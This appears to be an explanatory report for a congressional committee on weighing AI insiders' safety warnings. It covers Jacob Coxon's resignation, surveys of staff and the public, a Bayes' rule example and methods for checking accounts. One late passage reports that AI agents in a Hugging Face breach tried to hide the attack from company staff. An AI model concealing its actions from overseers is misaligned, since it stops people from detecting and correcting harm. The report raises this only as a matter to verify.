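AI company staff who speak out tend to be more worried than their colleagues, because someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to resign over it. A large audience also doesn't make a warning more likely to be true. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes Coxon's departure as a fairly ordinary safety resignation that spread because fear attracts attention and the year's events had made the public receptive.

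However, the sample can be skewed in both directions. Fear of retaliation keeps some worried employees quiet, and others may have already left or refused to join. Private surveys of a company's whole staff would be a better guide than resignations or silence. Anthropic has done one on how fast AI will progress, but no frontier company appears to have published one on how likely its staff think a catastrophe is.

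Employees also see only part of a company. Coxon worked on pretraining, which a former colleague, Will DePue, described as "building the brain" while someone else trained it to behave, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon therefore saw firsthand how quickly models were improving, but had less direct knowledge of the work to make them safe. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months.

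This is a good reason to discount his verdict on a whole company, but not what he reported from his own work. Samuel Marks's remark that concern tends to increase with seniority is some evidence against the idea that people worry because they see too little. But the remark is one researcher's impression, and senior staff may also have been thinking about these dangers for longer.

A more personal criticism is that Coxon already held his beliefs when he entered the industry. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) makes the fullest case. Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on building artificial general intelligence, accepts that Coxon is technically skilled and seems sincere. But he argues that before Coxon worked on a frontier model, he belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and often treats AI as a leading threat.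 Goertzel points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, and to a reported scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds the movement, though he concedes that the exact sum is now "online gossip". He believes Coxon entered the industry to change it from inside and timed his exit for effect.

Goertzel is right that Coxon's fears began before he joined OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people, while still at school. If he already expected disaster when he joined, Congress can learn less about what happens inside OpenAI from the fact that he expected it afterwards. The article also reports that supporters in AI safety groups, some of which have funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified his posts.

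The evidence for a plan to infiltrate the companies is much weaker. Former colleagues did not remember Coxon as especially vocal about safety. A friend who thought pretraining was dangerous tried to talk him out of working on it, but he continued. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked people in the safety community for advice. Lambert also thinks Coxon had no idea what would follow.

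Even a committed activist can accurately report that a test did not take place. Strong beliefs may lead someone to look harder for problems, or to see problems that aren't there, so the committee needs to check the observation no matter who made it. A grievance can have the same effects. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed have an obvious reason to resent the company, so a message they wrote before the dispute would be stronger evidence than a recollection from after it.

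Alarm about AI can also serve a company's interests. Critics have accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate its power and raise its valuation, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. A model that might destroy the world sounds like a powerful product, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that might put a smaller one out of business. Some of Coxon's critics see his resignation as part of a plot to win such rules.

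Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gains nothing if its value rises. But he also has OpenAI shares. When the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him in November why he had not given them up, he replied, "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." NDTV reports that he has not disclosed what they are worth. The shares could bias him either way, since strict regulation might reduce their value and excitement about the technology might increase it. A committee should ask any witness about such holdings and put the answer on the record.

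Coxon's critics have interests too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang has a point that a frightening forecast can do harm if it is wrong, for instance by pushing Congress into a badly designed law. But his company sells AI chips and would lose sales in a slowdown. If the committee discounted everyone with a financial interest, it would be left with very few people who know how frontier models work.

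### Two surveys that asked different questions

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults largely the same questions, using the polling company Morning Consult to survey the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Belief | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
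| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| AI already cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of adults who use AI at work |

The public's answers may be moving towards the staff's. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September, 44% of adults said yes, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

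Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. Roughly a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if privileged access explained this gap in expectations, the groups should also disagree about what AI can do now.

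An insider's access could matter. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that Anthropic's staff often try unreleased models and have larger budgets for using AI. They have also watched successive generations of models up close, which might teach them more about the rate of improvement than about any single model. But they chose to join a company founded on the belief that AI will be extremely powerful, and many own part of it. The survey cannot separate the effects of access from those of belief and ownership.

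Outside specialists seem to expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a panel's answers to questions about AGI from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

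The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The median superforecaster said 2047.

The surveys suggest that insiders expect faster progress than outsiders do, but they can't show how much faster, because the 2030 and 2050 forecasts are for different achievements. A system could make one great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than good lawyers and accountants at much of their work, so the same person could agree with both Anthropic's staff and the panel.

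Outside forecasters have sometimes been too cautious. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The median expert on the 2026 panel predicted that, by the end of the year, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. By 8 May, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

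These misses are a reason to take seriously insiders' predictions about what models will soon be able to do. They are much weaker support for predictions of extinction, because an AI can win a medal without being dangerous. AI experts also aren't always alarmed by the technology. In the institute's panel, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Stanford HAI (2026) found a wider gap on jobs, where 73% of experts and 23% of the public were positive.

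### What a report or a silence is worth

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate of how likely a claim is. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true, and how often it would appear if the claim were false.

Suppose a committee's staff want to know whether an AI company skipped a safety test. The numbers here are invented. Before hearing from anyone, the staff put the chance at 10%. If the company did skip the test, there is a 30% chance that an insider will report it. If it didn't, there is still a 3% chance that an insider will falsely report that it did, through a misunderstanding or out of malice.

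Now imagine 1,000 companies in this position. A hundred skipped the test, and insiders report 30 of them. The other 900 ran it, and insiders wrongly report 27 of those. The committee receives 57 reports, of which 30 are true, so the chance that any one of them is true is 30/57, or about 53%. Written as a formula, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(skipped | report) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

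If a second insider independently reports the same thing, the staff repeat the calculation with 53% as the starting point and get about 92%.

By the same calculation, silence is only slightly reassuring. Of the 1,000 companies, 943 produce no report, and 70 of those, about 7%, skipped the test. If fear of retaliation cuts both reporting rates by five-sixths, to 5% and 0.5%, the share of silent companies that skipped the test is about 9.6%, close to the starting estimate.

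| What the staff hear | Chance that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One report | 53% |
| Two independent reports | 92% |
| Silence, at the original reporting rates | 7% |
| Silence, when fear cuts both rates to a sixth | 9.6% |

In this example, fear does not make a report less credible, because a true report is still ten times as likely as a false one. But the committee now hears about only 5 of every 100 skipped tests instead of 30, so it can infer almost nothing from the absence of a report.

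The same calculation can include doubts about insiders. If grievances were so common that insiders made false reports 10% of the time, one report would raise the estimate only to 25%. If the second insider were only repeating the first, the estimate would stay at 53%.

In a small industry, it can be hard to judge whether insiders' accounts are independent of one another. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and the two had been on the same British mathematics Olympiad team, Hindustan Times reports. Their shared history doesn't make either of them wrong, but a committee should not treat their fears as unrelated pieces of evidence.

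The example also helps explain why forecasts deserve less weight. An insider who sincerely expects a catastrophe will probably warn of it whether or not it is going to happen, and without past cases nobody can estimate how much more likely such a warning is when a catastrophe is coming than when it isn't.

### Checking an account

For each new piece of evidence, committee staff can ask how likely they would be to see it if the insider were wrong. Documents are often strong evidence by this measure. If a company's software automatically logs every safety test, a missing entry would be hard to explain unless nobody ran the test, but if employees file the results by hand, someone may have forgotten. When an insider provides emails, staff should also ask the company for the whole thread, since she may have kept only the messages that support her.

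Staff should interview witnesses separately and ask each one how they know. Someone who saw the test being cancelled adds much more than someone who heard about it secondhand. Staff should also look for a colleague who thinks the insider is exaggerating. If that person agrees that the test did not happen but thinks it was unimportant, the committee has established the fact and can turn to whether the test mattered.

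The company's answer is most useful when the question is narrow. The company could write "We test all our models" about as easily if the insider were right, so that statement should hardly change our estimate of how likely the insider's account is to be true. A dated result from the test in question should lower that estimate a great deal. A refusal to answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers may advise an innocent company to say nothing.

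A third-party evaluator may be able to compare the insider's account with the company's logs. The staff should find out what the evaluator could see, what the company could remove from the evaluator's report, and whether the evaluator's researchers have ties to either side. Benton, for instance, went from Anthropic to METR. His experience could help METR understand Anthropic's records, but it would be better for a colleague to judge a dispute he had been involved in.

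A committee can apply these checks to accounts of the Hugging Face breach. According to Mint, OpenAI and independent researchers both reported that the agents had tried to hide the attack from the company's staff. OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, so a committee can rely on that finding. The two employees also claim that their complaints led to no new security measures. The committee could test this by requesting a record of every change to the monitoring between their emails and the breach.

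None of these checks can verify a forecast, but staff can make it more useful by asking for details. If Coxon thinks AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, staff could ask him how that would happen, what they should expect to see by mid-2027, and what would make him less worried. They could put the same questions to an expert who disagrees, then compare both sets of answers with what happens.
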